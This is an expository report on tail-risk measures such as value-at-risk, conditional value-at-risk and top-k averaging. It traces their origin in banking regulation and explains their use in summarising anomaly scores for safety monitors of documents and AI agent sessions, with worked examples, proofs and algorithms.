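# Tail-risk measures in safety-oriented anomaly detection: conditional value-at-risk and top-k averaging

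## What tail-risk measures are and where they came from

Tail-risk measures are statistics that describe only the worst few per cent of outcomes in a distribution, rather than all of them as an ordinary average does. Two widely used measures are value-at-risk (VaR), the level at which the worst cases begin, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of those cases. Both come from banking, where they describe how much an investment portfolio could lose when markets turn bad.

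Anomaly detection is the automatic search for unusual cases. A detector gives each case an anomaly score, which is higher the more unusual or dangerous the case looks. In safety work, unusual cases matter because a few of them do harm, as when a chatbot explains how to make a toxin or a software agent deletes a database that its user wanted to keep. The field mostly uses CVaR in a very simple form, the average of the k highest scores, to get from a long list of scores to a decision.

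### One item, many scores, one alarm

A detector usually produces more than one score per decision. A text monitor may score every word, a camera system every video frame, and a monitor for an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running commands) every action. But an alarm applies to a larger unit, such as the whole document, driving scene or agent session, which this report calls the item. Someone has to choose a rule, called the summary here, that turns the item's scores into one number for the detector to compare with a threshold.

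The mean and the maximum are the obvious ways to combine an item's scores into one. The mean can hide a short burst of high scores by averaging it with the ordinary scores around it, a problem usually called dilution. The maximum depends on a single score, so one detector error anywhere in a long item is enough to cause a false alarm.

Three invented lists show the difference. Each contains 20 scores between 0 and 1, such as one for each sentence of a short document. List A has eighteen scores of 0.05, one of 0.7 and one of 0.9. List B has twenty scores of 0.15. List C has nineteen scores of 0.05 and one of 0.9.

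| Summary | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.0925 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two highest | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.475 |

The mean ranks B first, although no sentence in B stands out. An alarm threshold of 0.14 on the mean would flag B but not A or C. The maximum ranks B last but gives A and C the same 0.9, so no threshold can flag one without the other. The average of the two highest scores separates all three, so a threshold of 0.6 flags A alone and one of 0.3 flags A and C.

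Whether A should rank above C depends on what the lone 0.9 in C represents. If it is a glitch, the ranking is right. If it is one sentence with a working recipe for a poison, C is as bad as A and the maximum was the better summary. When we average the top two scores, we assume that two high scores are better evidence of trouble than one.

The number of scores in the average matters as much as the decision to average. If the summary averages the nine highest scores instead of the two highest, list C's result is about 0.144, which is below B's. List A ties with B at fifteen scores and falls below it at sixteen. Including that many scores brings the summary closer to the mean of the whole list, so the low scores again dilute the high ones.

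### Definitions

Sort the n scores of an item from worst to best, so that s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ. The top-k average is

T(k) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k.

The top-k average of n scores is the maximum when k = 1 and the mean when k = n. The share of scores averaged, k/n, is called the tail fraction and usually written α. Averaging the top 2 of 20 scores gives α = 0.1.

VaR and CVaR extend the same idea from a list to any random quantity. Let S be a quantity for which higher means worse: a loss, a harm, an anomaly score. VaR at tail fraction α is a quantile, the boundary of the worst α share of cases:

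VaR(α) = the smallest number v for which the probability of S > v is at most α.

CVaR is the average of the quantiles beyond that boundary:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ VaR(p) dp, with p running from 0 to α.

The integral averages VaR over all tail fractions up to α. VaR(0.01) marks the start of the worst 1% of cases and VaR(0.02) the start of the worst 2%, so averaging these boundaries up to α gives the average of the worst α share of cases. If no single value of S has positive probability, the formula reduces to the expected value of S given that S exceeds VaR(α). For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, VaR(0.025) is about 1.96 and CVaR(0.025) is about 2.34. CVaR is never below VaR at the same tail fraction, because it averages values at or above VaR.

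Carlo Acerbi, then at the Italian bank Abaxbank, and the mathematician Dirk Tasche connected the formula to the top-k average. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) began with two questions a bank might ask about the worst α share of its outcomes. The first is what the *minimum* loss is, which is VaR, and the second is what the *expected* loss is. To estimate the expected loss from data, they sorted n observed outcomes and averaged the worst nα of them, rounding nα down to a whole number. This is the top-k average with k = nα, and it converges to CVaR(α) as n grows. Acerbi and Tasche count profits as positive, so the worst outcomes are the lowest and every formula starts with a minus sign. If losses are counted as positive instead, the minus sign disappears and the worst outcomes are the highest. A tail that contains a fractional number of scores, such as 2.5% of 20, needs a more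 careful sample formula than rounding.

The sample version of VaR in the same paper is the k-th worst outcome. At α = 0.1, this is 0.7 for list A, 0.15 for list B and 0.05 for list C. In list C, the k-th worst outcome is one of the ordinary scores, so VaR does not reflect the 0.9 above it. List A has a gap between its second-highest score, 0.7, and its third-highest, 0.05. The k-th-worst rule puts VaR at the top of this gap, 0.7, while the probability definition puts it at the bottom, 0.05. Software packages differ on such points. The tail average of list A is 0.8 under either convention, because the same two scores are in the tail wherever the boundary falls in the gap.

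Finance usually names the level by the share of cases *outside* the tail. A "97.5% expected shortfall" is therefore CVaR at α = 0.025, and a "99.9% VaR" is VaR at α = 0.001. In a list of 400 scores, α = 0.025 means the ten highest. Some authors also use α for the share outside the tail, so "α = 0.95" usually means the worst 5%.

### From a bank's daily report to a rule for banks

In the late 1980s Dennis Weatherstone, the new chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked his staff for a daily report that measured and explained the risks of the whole firm. A few years later the bank offered the report's method to the market as RiskMetrics, and its 1994 technical document made value-at-risk (VaR) the preferred measure among investment banks. Previously, the usual measure was the standard deviation of a portfolio's value, which counts a surprising gain as risk just as it does a surprising loss. VaR measures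 only losses, and it gave the board a single amount of money, such as the most the firm should lose on all but the worst 1% of days.

VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Acerbi and Tasche remarked that it is easy to invent two portfolios with the same VaR but very different losses in the same set of worst cases.

In *Thinking Coherently* (1997) and *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set out four conditions that any sensible measure of risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. Value-at-risk (VaR) fails one of the four, subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two portfolios held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

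Banks kept using VaR regardless. Acerbi and Tasche called the period after 1997 a four-year impasse and attributed it to the lack of a coherent measure as simple and widely applicable as VaR. Without one, they argued, many practitioners came to treat coherence as optional. Acerbi and Tasche knew of no risk management textbook that had mentioned that VaR was not coherent.

Several groups solved this problem at nearly the same time. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed how to find the portfolio with the lowest CVaR by minimising a convex function. Ordinary linear programming software can do this when the losses are linear in the holdings. Their follow-up paper, published in 2002, extended the theory to distributions in which single values have positive probability. In 2001, Acerbi, Claudio Nordio and Carlo Sirtori gave an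 explicit formula for the tail average and a general proof that it is subadditive. Acerbi and Tasche then showed how the different versions were related in two papers published in 2002. Acerbi and Tasche also assured banks that a system built for VaR could switch to the new measure with almost no extra computation.

This quantity has many names because several researchers worked on it early on. Rockafellar and Uryasev called it "conditional value-at-risk", while Acerbi and his co-authors called it "expected shortfall". Other texts use "average value-at-risk", "tail value-at-risk", "expected tail loss" or "superquantile". In most uses, all these names refer to the same number.

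The exception is the tail conditional expectation, used by Artzner and his co-authors, which averages every outcome at least as bad as VaR. It equals CVaR for smooth distributions but can be far off for lists with ties, such as list C. At α = 0.1 the second-highest score in C is 0.05, and all twenty scores are at least 0.05, so the tail conditional expectation is the mean of the entire list, 0.0925. The top-2 average is 0.475. Acerbi and Tasche preferred the name "expected shortfall" because the word "conditional" in CVaR was meant to describe the conditional average, which differs from CVaR when ties occur. They also noted that an earlier proof of coherence, by Georg Pflug in 2000, had confused the two. Anomaly scores often tie, for instance when a detector rounds its output or returns zero for everything ordinary. Anyone who implements CVaR as "the mean of all scores above the quantile"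 should therefore check which of the two quantities the code computes.

Bank regulation is now the largest institutional user of the tail average. In January 2019, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global banking standards, settled revised rules for market risk (the risk of losses from moving prices) that replace VaR with expected shortfall as the main measure. The Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter for banks that run their own risk models, sets the level at the 97.5th percentile, which is α = 0.025. A bank must compute the figure every day, for the bank as a whole and for each trading desk that uses such models, starting from price changes over ten days. It must also calibrate the figure to a period of stress, defined as the worst twelve months for its current portfolio in a record that goes back at least to 2007. This requirement makes sense because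 a tail average computed from a quiet year doesn't show how large losses can be in a period of stress.

The Basel Committee still requires a VaR model for default risk, the risk that a borrower or issuer fails to pay, with a one-year horizon and a 99.9% level (α = 0.001). It accepts that banks cannot check such a model at that level in the standard way, by comparing its predictions with what then happened, and tells them to rely on stress tests and scenario analysis instead.

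The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force of their own, so the extent to which these rules are in force varies by country. By October 2025, the Committee counted the market risk standards as in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions, almost three years after the due date of 1 January 2023. In March 2026, the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had adopted the outstanding standards or would shortly do so. This higher figure covers all the outstanding Basel III standards, not just those for market risk, and includes members that had not yet adopted them.

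The European Union postponed its market risk rules for two years. They are now due to start on 1 January 2027, with three years of temporary relief, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, June 2026). Three US agencies proposed their version on 19 March 2026. The Federal Reserve's fact sheet, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), justifies replacing VaR on the grounds that a measure based on expected shortfall "better accounts for tail risk". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote before the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

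*Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that BMO and UBS, which are already under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. They therefore apply the regulator's set formulas instead of computing their own expected shortfall.

Regulators have come to prefer the tail average, and practitioners are adopting it more slowly. Neither fact is much evidence about how well it works for alarms. Regulators use it to estimate how much capital a bank needs to survive a bad period, while a detector is used to decide whether to interrupt someone now. The two uses also average over different kinds of things.

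### Three populations with a tail

"The worst 5%" is incomplete until we specify what it is 5% of. Work on safety and anomaly detection commonly gives three answers. The formula for CVaR is the same in each, so it is easy to reuse a number from one setting in another where it means something different.

**Scores within one item.** An agent's session contains 100 actions, one with an anomaly score of 1 and 99 with a score of 0. At α = 0.05, the tail is the five highest scores, and their average is 0.2. Lists A, B and C are also scores within one item. The average describes scores that already exist and doesn't forecast anything. It can still mislead, because the scores may be wrong and because it depends on the length of the item. If the same session had run to 200 actions with no further anomaly, the worst 5% would be ten actions and the average would fall to 0.1, even though the agent had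 done the same bad thing. A rule that always averages the top five scores would still give 0.2.

**Possible outcomes of one action.** An agent is about to run a command that has a 1% chance of destroying a database, a harm of 1, and a 99% chance of doing no harm. The worst 5% of possibilities includes the 1% chance of disaster and 4% of harmless outcomes, so CVaR(0.05) is 0.01 / 0.05, again 0.2. Only one of these outcomes will happen, so the calculation relies on a model's probabilities and is only as accurate as they are. If the true chance of disaster is 2%, the true CVaR is 0.4. Finance built the measure for this kind of population, where the outcomes are a portfolio's possible profits or losses at a fixed future date. Because the result depends on the model, the Basel rules contain many requirements about where a bank's data come from.

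**Items in a deployment.** A company runs 1,000 agent sessions in a day. Ten of them end in a harm of 1 and the rest in no harm. The worst 5% is 50 sessions, including the ten harmful ones, so the average harm is again 0.2. This number describes the service as a whole. The company can use it to check whether today was worse than yesterday, or whether a new model does more damage in its bad sessions than the old one did, but not to decide which session to stop. The number also depends on how many harmless sessions the company runs. If it had run another 1,000 that day, the worst 5% would have been 100 sessions and the average would have halved to 0.1, even though the number of harmful sessions was still ten.

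The three cases call for different responses. A session with an internal tail average of 0.2 may warrant human review of its one odd action. A command with a CVaR of 0.2 calls for a decision before it runs, perhaps to make a backup or ask for permission. A deployment with a CVaR of 0.2 calls for work on the system, since ten people have already been harmed.

One population can also be nested inside another. A monitor might compute the top-5 average of the action scores in each session and raise an alarm when it is high. An analyst might then take the averages from all sessions in a month and average the worst 1% of them. The result depends on two tail fractions, 5% of the actions if a session has 100 of them and 1% of the sessions, and anyone who quotes it needs to give both.

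## Why average the tail instead of reading off a quantile

The main argument for the tail average rests on the four conditions that Artzner and his co-authors set for a coherent risk measure. In the table, X and Y are quantities for which higher means worse, and ρ is the risk measure.

| Axiom | Condition | For losses | For the scores of one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≤ Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | A portfolio that never loses more than another is no riskier | Raising one sentence's score never lowers the document's summary |
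| Subadditivity | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | Two portfolios together carry no more risk than the sum of their separate risks | If two detectors score the same sentences and we add their scores, the summary of the totals is at most the sum of the two summaries |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for h > 0 | Doubling every holding doubles the risk | Moving from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale multiplies the summary by 100 |
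| Translation invariance | ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a | A certain extra loss of 10 adds 10 to the risk | Adding 0.1 to every score adds 0.1 to the summary |

The mean, the maximum and the top-k average meet all four conditions. A quantile meets all of them except subadditivity, which Acerbi and Tasche considered essential to any sensible set of axioms. They gave the example of a bank that sets aside capital for each branch based on that branch's own risk. If the risk measure is subadditive, the regulator knows that the branches' combined capital is enough for the whole bank, which may otherwise need far more. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, repeats a related argument from Artzner's group that a company could lower its measured risk by splitting itself up if the subadditivity inequality were reversed.

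Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied dropped positive homogeneity because a very large holding can be hard to sell in a falling market, so ten times the holding may carry more than ten times the risk. They replaced it and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity, which requires that the risk of a half-and-half mix of two positions not exceed the average of their risks. CVaR also meets this condition, but VaR does not.

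### Two loans

If two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 5%, because its chance of losing more than 0 is only 4%. The pair loses nothing with probability 92.16%, 100 with probability 7.68% and 200 with probability 0.16%. Its chance of losing more than 0 is 7.84%, which is above 5%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though the VaRs of the two loans add up to 0. Brehmer uses almost the same example.

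CVaR gives a more sensible result. For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 4% chance of losing 100 and another 1% with no loss, so CVaR is (0.04 × 100) / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% chance of losing 200 and 4.84% from the outcomes that lose 100, so CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2. This is well below the sum of the two loans' separate CVaRs, 80 + 80 = 160.

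The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent whose commands each have a 4% chance of destroying something. A rule that approves every command with a VaR of 0 at α = 5% would approve 25 of these commands in a row. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one destroys something is about 64%.

If a single loan could lose a million instead of 100, its VaR would still be 0, while its CVaR would be 800,000.

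VaR is subadditive for some distributions. When losses are jointly normal and α is at most one half, VaR is the mean plus a fixed nonnegative multiple of the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. Brehmer notes that the result extends to all elliptical distributions. But rare, severe harms look much more like the loans than like a normal distribution.

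### Why the average passes

Acerbi and Tasche prove in three lines that the average of the worst w outcomes is subadditive. Suppose there are n scenarios, with losses Xᵢ and Yᵢ in scenario i. Let W be the set of the w scenarios in which the total Xᵢ + Yᵢ is highest. The sum of the totals over W is the sum of the X losses over W plus the sum of the Y losses over W. The X part cannot exceed the sum of the w largest X losses, since no choice of w scenarios gives a higher sum than that. The same holds for Y. Dividing by w gives

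worst-w average of (X + Y) ≤ worst-w average of X + worst-w average of Y.

An example with four scenarios shows why this argument doesn't work for a quantile. Let X be 9, 1, 3, 1 and let Y be 1, 9, 1, 3, so that the totals are 10, 10, 4, 4. With w = 2, the tail averages of X and Y are 6 each, and the tail average of the total is 10, which is less than their sum of 12. The second-worst outcomes of X and Y are 3 each, but the second-worst total is 10, which is more than their sum of 6. The second-worst outcome leaves out the one very bad scenario in each of X and Y, but the total has two very bad scenarios, so one of them is second-worst.

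The sample average converges to CVaR as n grows, so the inequality carries over to whole distributions. When X and Y always rise and fall together, the same scenarios are the worst for both, so the two sides are equal and combining X and Y gives no diversification benefit.

### Ties

The tail conditional expectation, the mean of all outcomes at least as bad as VaR, is not subadditive for the loans. Each loan has a VaR of 0, and every outcome is at least as bad as 0, so the conditional mean is the ordinary mean, 4. The pair has a VaR of 100, and the mean of the outcomes that lose 100 or more is 8 / 0.0784, or about 102, far more than the 4 + 4 = 8 for the two loans taken separately.

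A tie at the boundary changes how much of the distribution the formula averages. It averages 100% of the outcomes for one loan and 7.84% for the pair, but the proof above needs the same w for X, Y and their total. Counting only outcomes strictly worse than VaR doesn't help, because the formula then averages too few outcomes, 4% for one loan and 0.16% for the pair.

Acerbi and Tasche repair the definition by removing the excess. With losses counted as positive and v = VaR(α), their formula is

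CVaR(α) = (1/α) × { E[S; S ≥ v] − v × (P(S ≥ v) − α) }.

Here E[S; S ≥ v] is the contribution to the mean from outcomes of v or worse, which is 8 for the pair. These outcomes have a total probability of 0.0784, which is 0.0284 more than the 0.05 tail, so the formula subtracts 100 × 0.0284 = 2.84. Dividing the remaining 5.16 by 0.05 gives 103.2 again. For smooth distributions the correction is zero.

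### Small changes in the tail fraction

The choice of α = 5% over 4% is largely arbitrary, so a risk figure should not depend heavily on it. For one loan, a small change in α can move VaR from 100 to 0.

| Tail fraction α | VaR | Mean of outcomes at least as bad as VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4.1% | 0 | 4 | 97.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 40 |

CVaR changes gradually with α because it is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Raising α from 3.9% to 4.1% adds only 0.2 percentage points to the range being averaged, so even a large jump in VaR within that addition has little effect. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR is continuous in α for every distribution with a finite expected loss. They use an example of two bonds that never default together to show that VaR and the conditional mean can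 both jump as α changes.

They also point out that at exactly α = 4%, any number between 0 and 100 is a valid quantile for the loan, so the usual sample estimate of VaR keeps switching between 0 and 100 however many loans we observe. The sample tail average converges to 100.

On a short list of scores, the top-k average and the k-th highest score both change in steps as k changes, but the average changes in smaller steps. In list A, which has scores of 0.9, 0.7 and eighteen of 0.05, going from k = 2 to k = 3 lowers the top-k average from 0.8 to 0.55 and the k-th highest score from 0.7 to 0.05.

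### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives every outcome in the tail the same weight. Acerbi generalised it in 2002 to what he called spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles:

ρ(S) = ∫ φ(p) VaR(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

The weights φ(p) must be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never increase with p. Since p = 0 is the worst end of the distribution, the third condition means that a worse outcome never gets less weight than a better one. For CVaR, φ is 1/α up to p = α and zero after it. For the mean, φ is 1 everywhere. VaR puts all its weight at p = α and none on worse outcomes, which breaks the third condition, the one that guarantees subadditivity.

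For a list of scores, a spectral measure is a weighted average whose weights never increase from the highest score to the lowest. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three highest scores give 0.67 for list A. Mixing 20% of the maximum, 20% of the top-2 average and 60% of the top-3 average gives the same number. Brehmer sets out the proof that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions, and the mixture inherits their coherence. A monitor that scores an agent's sequence of actions can use such weights to emphasise the worst possibilities without discarding the rest.

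### The worst case under limited reweighting

CVaR also answers a question about a model that may be wrong. Suppose an adversary may change the probability of every outcome, but can multiply none of them by more than 1/α. The largest mean the adversary can produce is exactly CVaR:

CVaR(α) = the maximum of E[qS] over all weights q with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1/α and E[q] = 1.

At α = 5%, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 20. For one loan, it does best by raising the chance of default from 4% to 80%, which makes the mean loss 80. For the pair, it raises the chance of losing 200 from 0.16% to 3.2% and puts the remaining 96.8% on losing 100, which makes the mean loss 103.2. Acerbi and Tasche prove the closely related result that the average loss within any event of probability α or more is at most CVaR.

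In the earlier example of 1,000 agent sessions, CVaR(0.05) was 0.2. So if a change in users alters the mix of sessions, the mean harm stays at or below 0.2 as long as no kind of session becomes more than 20 times as common and each kind remains as harmful as before. The guarantee doesn't cover outcomes missing from the original data, because 20 times a frequency of zero is still zero.

### The objection that nobody can check it

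Suppose two models forecast the CVaR of tomorrow's losses, and we want to know which forecasts better. We usually choose a penalty that depends on the forecast and the actual loss, and average it over many days. This is a fair test only if the true value gives a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if a penalty with this property exists.

The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty. VaR is also elicitable, with a weighted absolute error as the penalty. At α = 5%, this penalty weights each unit of underestimation 19 times as heavily as each unit of overestimation.

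*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that when the penalty doesn't fit the quantity being forecast, a constant guess can score better than the true mean. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset's value. One forecaster knew the process that generated the data and always gave the true mean, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The first forecaster was well ahead on squared error, but the pessimist narrowly beat the first forecaster on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist did so on relative error, 0.87 to 0.97.

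For CVaR, Gneiting proved that no suitable penalty exists unless we restrict the possible distributions. His argument starts from the fact that if one forecast is the best for each of two distributions, it must also be among the best when a coin toss decides which distribution applies, because the expected penalty is just the average of the two. CVaR doesn't behave this way. Take α = 5% and these two distributions, with numbers chosen to fit his construction:

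- The first loses 0 with probability 95%, 20 with probability 2.5% and 80 with probability 2.5%.
- The second loses 40 with probability 95% and 50 with probability 5%.

Both distributions have a CVaR of 50. When a coin toss chooses between them, the worst 5% of the mixture consists of 1.25% at 80, 2.5% at 50 and 1.25% at 40, so its CVaR is 55. Any penalty that makes 50 the best forecast for each distribution also makes 50 a best forecast for the mixture, so 55 cannot be the only best one. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that when a quantity is not elicitable, comparing forecast errors cannot show which forecast of it is best.

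The reply came a few years later. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, provided the distributions have finite means and unique quantiles. The variance was already known to work this way, since it isn't elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. With losses counted as positive, one penalty from their family for a forecast v of VaR and c of CVaR, when the loss turns out to be s, is

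e^(−c) × [ v + max(s − v, 0)/α − c − 1 ].

Whatever c is, the expected value of v + max(S − v, 0)/α is lowest when v is the true VaR, and its lowest value is the true CVaR. With v set to the true VaR, the whole expression is lowest when c equals the true CVaR. The coin-toss example is no longer a problem because its two distributions have different VaRs, 0 and 40, so no single pair (v, c) is the right forecast for both.

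I find this reply convincing for most purposes, though it has a cost.

Fissler and Ziegel also show that, under mild conditions, no such penalty splits into separate parts for VaR and CVaR. The test therefore ranks each model's VaR and CVaR forecasts as a pair, and a model with the better CVaR forecast can rank lower because its VaR forecast was poor.

Another option is to use expectiles, which are both coherent and elicitable. At the 5% level, the expectile of a loss is the number for which the average shortfall below it is 19 times the average excess above it. For one loan, the expectile is about 44. This definition is harder to explain than "the average of the worst 5%". Expectiles can also show a benefit from diversification even when two losses always rise and fall together. Brehmer compares the three measures and concludes that CVaR is the most convincing in theory, now that joint elicitability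 has removed the main advantage of expectiles. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) proposes a new class of measures that are elicitable by design.

### The objection that one bad number can ruin it

Suppose the five worst of 100 recorded losses are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6. At α = 5%, the tail average is 8 and the VaR, taken as the fifth-worst loss, is 6. If a logging error turns the 10 into 1,000, the tail average rises to 206 and the VaR is still 6. In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo argued that this kind of sensitivity is a reason to prefer VaR. Fissler and Ziegel list them on one side of an open debate, opposite Volker Krätschmer and his co-authors, who argue that the classical statistical notions of robustness are not necessarily the right ones for measuring risk.

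Those notions are doubtful here because the loss of 1,000, if it really happened, is the most important number in the data, and a measure that stays at 6 does not reflect it. No formula can distinguish a logging error from a disaster, so someone has to check the largest values. Automatic trimming gives the worst outcomes zero weight, which breaks the rule for spectral measures and can make the measure fail subadditivity again.

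VaR, like any quantile, resists a large error in one extreme value, but a small error in a probability near the cutoff can change it completely. Suppose a loan loses 100 if it defaults. If we estimate its chance of default at 4.9%, its VaR at α = 5% is 0, and if we estimate 5.1%, its VaR is 100. Its CVaR changes only from 98 to 100.

A single faulty anomaly score can distort the top-k average more when scores have a wider range. Changing one score changes the average by at most 1/k of that change. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and k = 5, one faulty score can raise the average by at most 0.2. The increase has no such bound when scores have no upper limit.

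### Ranking items and reporting a figure

These theorems show which mistakes a summary can make, and some of those mistakes matter only for certain uses. They don't imply that a top-k average catches more dangerous items than a quantile does. Whether it does depends on what the dangerous items look like, and only experiments can settle that.

A detector that ranks documents or sessions needs monotonicity, since otherwise an item could look safer after one of its parts became more suspicious. Positive homogeneity and translation invariance ensure that a change of units doesn't change the ranking, but nonlinear rescalings such as squares or logarithms still can. Suppose the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in one item and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. The top-2 average ranks the second item higher, 0.55 to 0.5. If we square the scores first, it ranks the first item higher, 0.41 to 0.305. A ranking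 by the k-th highest score stays the same under any increasing rescaling, which is an advantage of quantiles when the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

Subadditivity is important for reporting when an operator sets a risk limit for each agent or service and wants the limits to add up to a bound on the total. It matters little for ranking unless a team adds up the scores of several detectors. The worst-case reading is also mainly useful for reporting, and for decisions about actions that haven't happened yet.

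Elicitability matters when an operator has to choose between two models that predict tail harm. The operator should then get both VaR and CVaR from each model and compare the pairs. Elicitability does not matter for ranking by existing scores, because the top-k average is calculated from those scores and there is no forecast to test.

Faulty values and the treatment of ties matter whether a tail average is used for ranking or reporting. In a ranking, one faulty score can cause a false alarm, and a tie at the boundary can turn the tail average into the mean of all the item's scores. In a report, one faulty record can dominate the published figure, so the operator should publish the largest losses alongside that figure.

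## Computing the tail average from a finite list of scores

The tail average of n scores is the mean of the k largest, where k = nα and α is the chosen tail fraction. Finding the k largest scores takes most of the computation, and there are several ways to do it.

### Sorting, selecting and streaming

The simplest program sorts the list and averages the k highest scores. Sorting takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or roughly 1.7 million for a document of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Much of this work is unnecessary, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the scores within the tail or below it.

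A selection algorithm such as quickselect avoids that work. It picks one score as a pivot, splits the list into scores above and below the pivot, and continues only in the part that contains the k-th largest score. At the end, the k largest scores are grouped together in no particular order. On average this takes a small multiple of n comparisons, although repeated poor pivots can raise the number towards n². For lists of a few hundred scores, the choice of algorithm hardly matters.

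A monitor that watches an agent or a camera live receives its scores one at a time. It can keep the k highest scores so far in a heap, a data structure that gives immediate access to its smallest entry. If a new score is higher than that entry, the monitor replaces the entry with the new score, which takes about log₂ k steps. Otherwise it discards the new score. Processing n scores takes about n log₂ k steps in the worst case, but usually far fewer. When scores arrive in random order, the i-th score enters the heap with probability k/i. With k = 100 and n = 100,000, only about 690 scores enter the heap after the first hundred.

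The heap works this well only if k is fixed. If α is fixed instead, k grows with the stream, and the monitor may need a score that it has already discarded. At α = 0.1, the tail holds one score after ten actions and two after twenty. If the two highest scores both came in the first ten actions, a monitor that kept only one of them can't compute the average at action twenty. To avoid this, the monitor has to store every score, or keep the αN highest if the maximum length N is known in advance. With fixed k, the running average never falls once k scores have arrived, but with fixed α it can fall as the session gets longer. A monitor that checks a fixed-α average only at the end may therefore miss a value that was above the threshold halfway through.

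Sometimes computing the scores takes most of the time. *Computation of Expected Shortfall by fast detection of worst scenarios* (Bouchard, Reghai and Virrion, 2020) considers a bank that must find its six worst losses among 253 market scenarios, where each loss comes from a slow simulation. The algorithm first simulates a few paths for every scenario. Then, over several rounds, it drops the scenarios that look far from the worst six and simulates more paths for the rest. Under the paper's assumptions about simulation error, the probability of ranking a mild scenario above a severe one falls exponentially with the number of paths. A text monitor could save computation in the same way by running a fast model on every passage and a slower one on only the most suspicious.

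### The tail average as a minimum

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula for CVaR that involves no ranking at all. For a list of n scores it is

CVaR(α) = the minimum over λ of λ + (1/(nα)) × Σ max(sᵢ − λ, 0).

Here λ is a trial boundary for the tail. The sum adds up how far each score lies above λ and ignores all the scores below it. For list A (0.9, 0.7 and eighteen scores of 0.05) at α = 0.1, nα is 2, and the expression takes these values:

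| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the expression | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The minimum is 0.8, the top-2 average. To see why this happens for any list, suppose that nα is a whole number k and raise λ slightly. The first term grows by the same amount. Each score above λ contributes 1/k times that amount less than before. If m scores lie above λ, the slope is therefore 1 − m/k. It is negative while more than k scores lie above λ, zero when exactly k do, and positive when fewer do, so the expression reaches its minimum at λ = sₖ, the k-th largest score. At that point its value is

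sₖ + (1/k) × [(s₁ − sₖ) + … + (sₖ − sₖ)] = (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k,

which is the top-k average. In list A the expression is flat from 0.05 to 0.7, the gap between the third-highest and second-highest scores. Its two ends are the two values that different conventions give for VaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev stressed that the formula can be used to compute CVaR without computing VaR first. They assumed a distribution without jumps. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the formula also holds with ties, and that every λ between the two conventions' values for VaR gives the same answer. *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (Hu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) uses the version for sums, in which the sum of the k largest scores is the minimum over λ of kλ + Σ max(sᵢ − λ, 0). Versions like this are popular in machine learning because an optimiser can adjust λ together with a model's parameters.

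The formula is also useful for monitoring. Since the tail average is the minimum over λ, any λ gives an upper bound on it. A monitor that fixes λ in advance therefore needs only one running total to establish that a finished session's tail average is at most, say, 0.3. How tight the bound is depends on how close λ is to the boundary of the tail.

### A tail that cuts through a score

With 20 scores and α = 0.075, nα is 1.5. The tail of list A then consists of the whole of the highest score and half of the second-highest:

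(0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) / 1.5 = 0.833.

Rounding k down to 1 gives 0.9, and rounding it up to 2 gives 0.8. The minimisation formula needs no rounding, and at λ = 0.7 it gives 0.7 + 0.2/1.5, again 0.833. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the same calculation as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the outcomes beyond it. For list A, the weights are one third on 0.7 and two thirds on 0.9.

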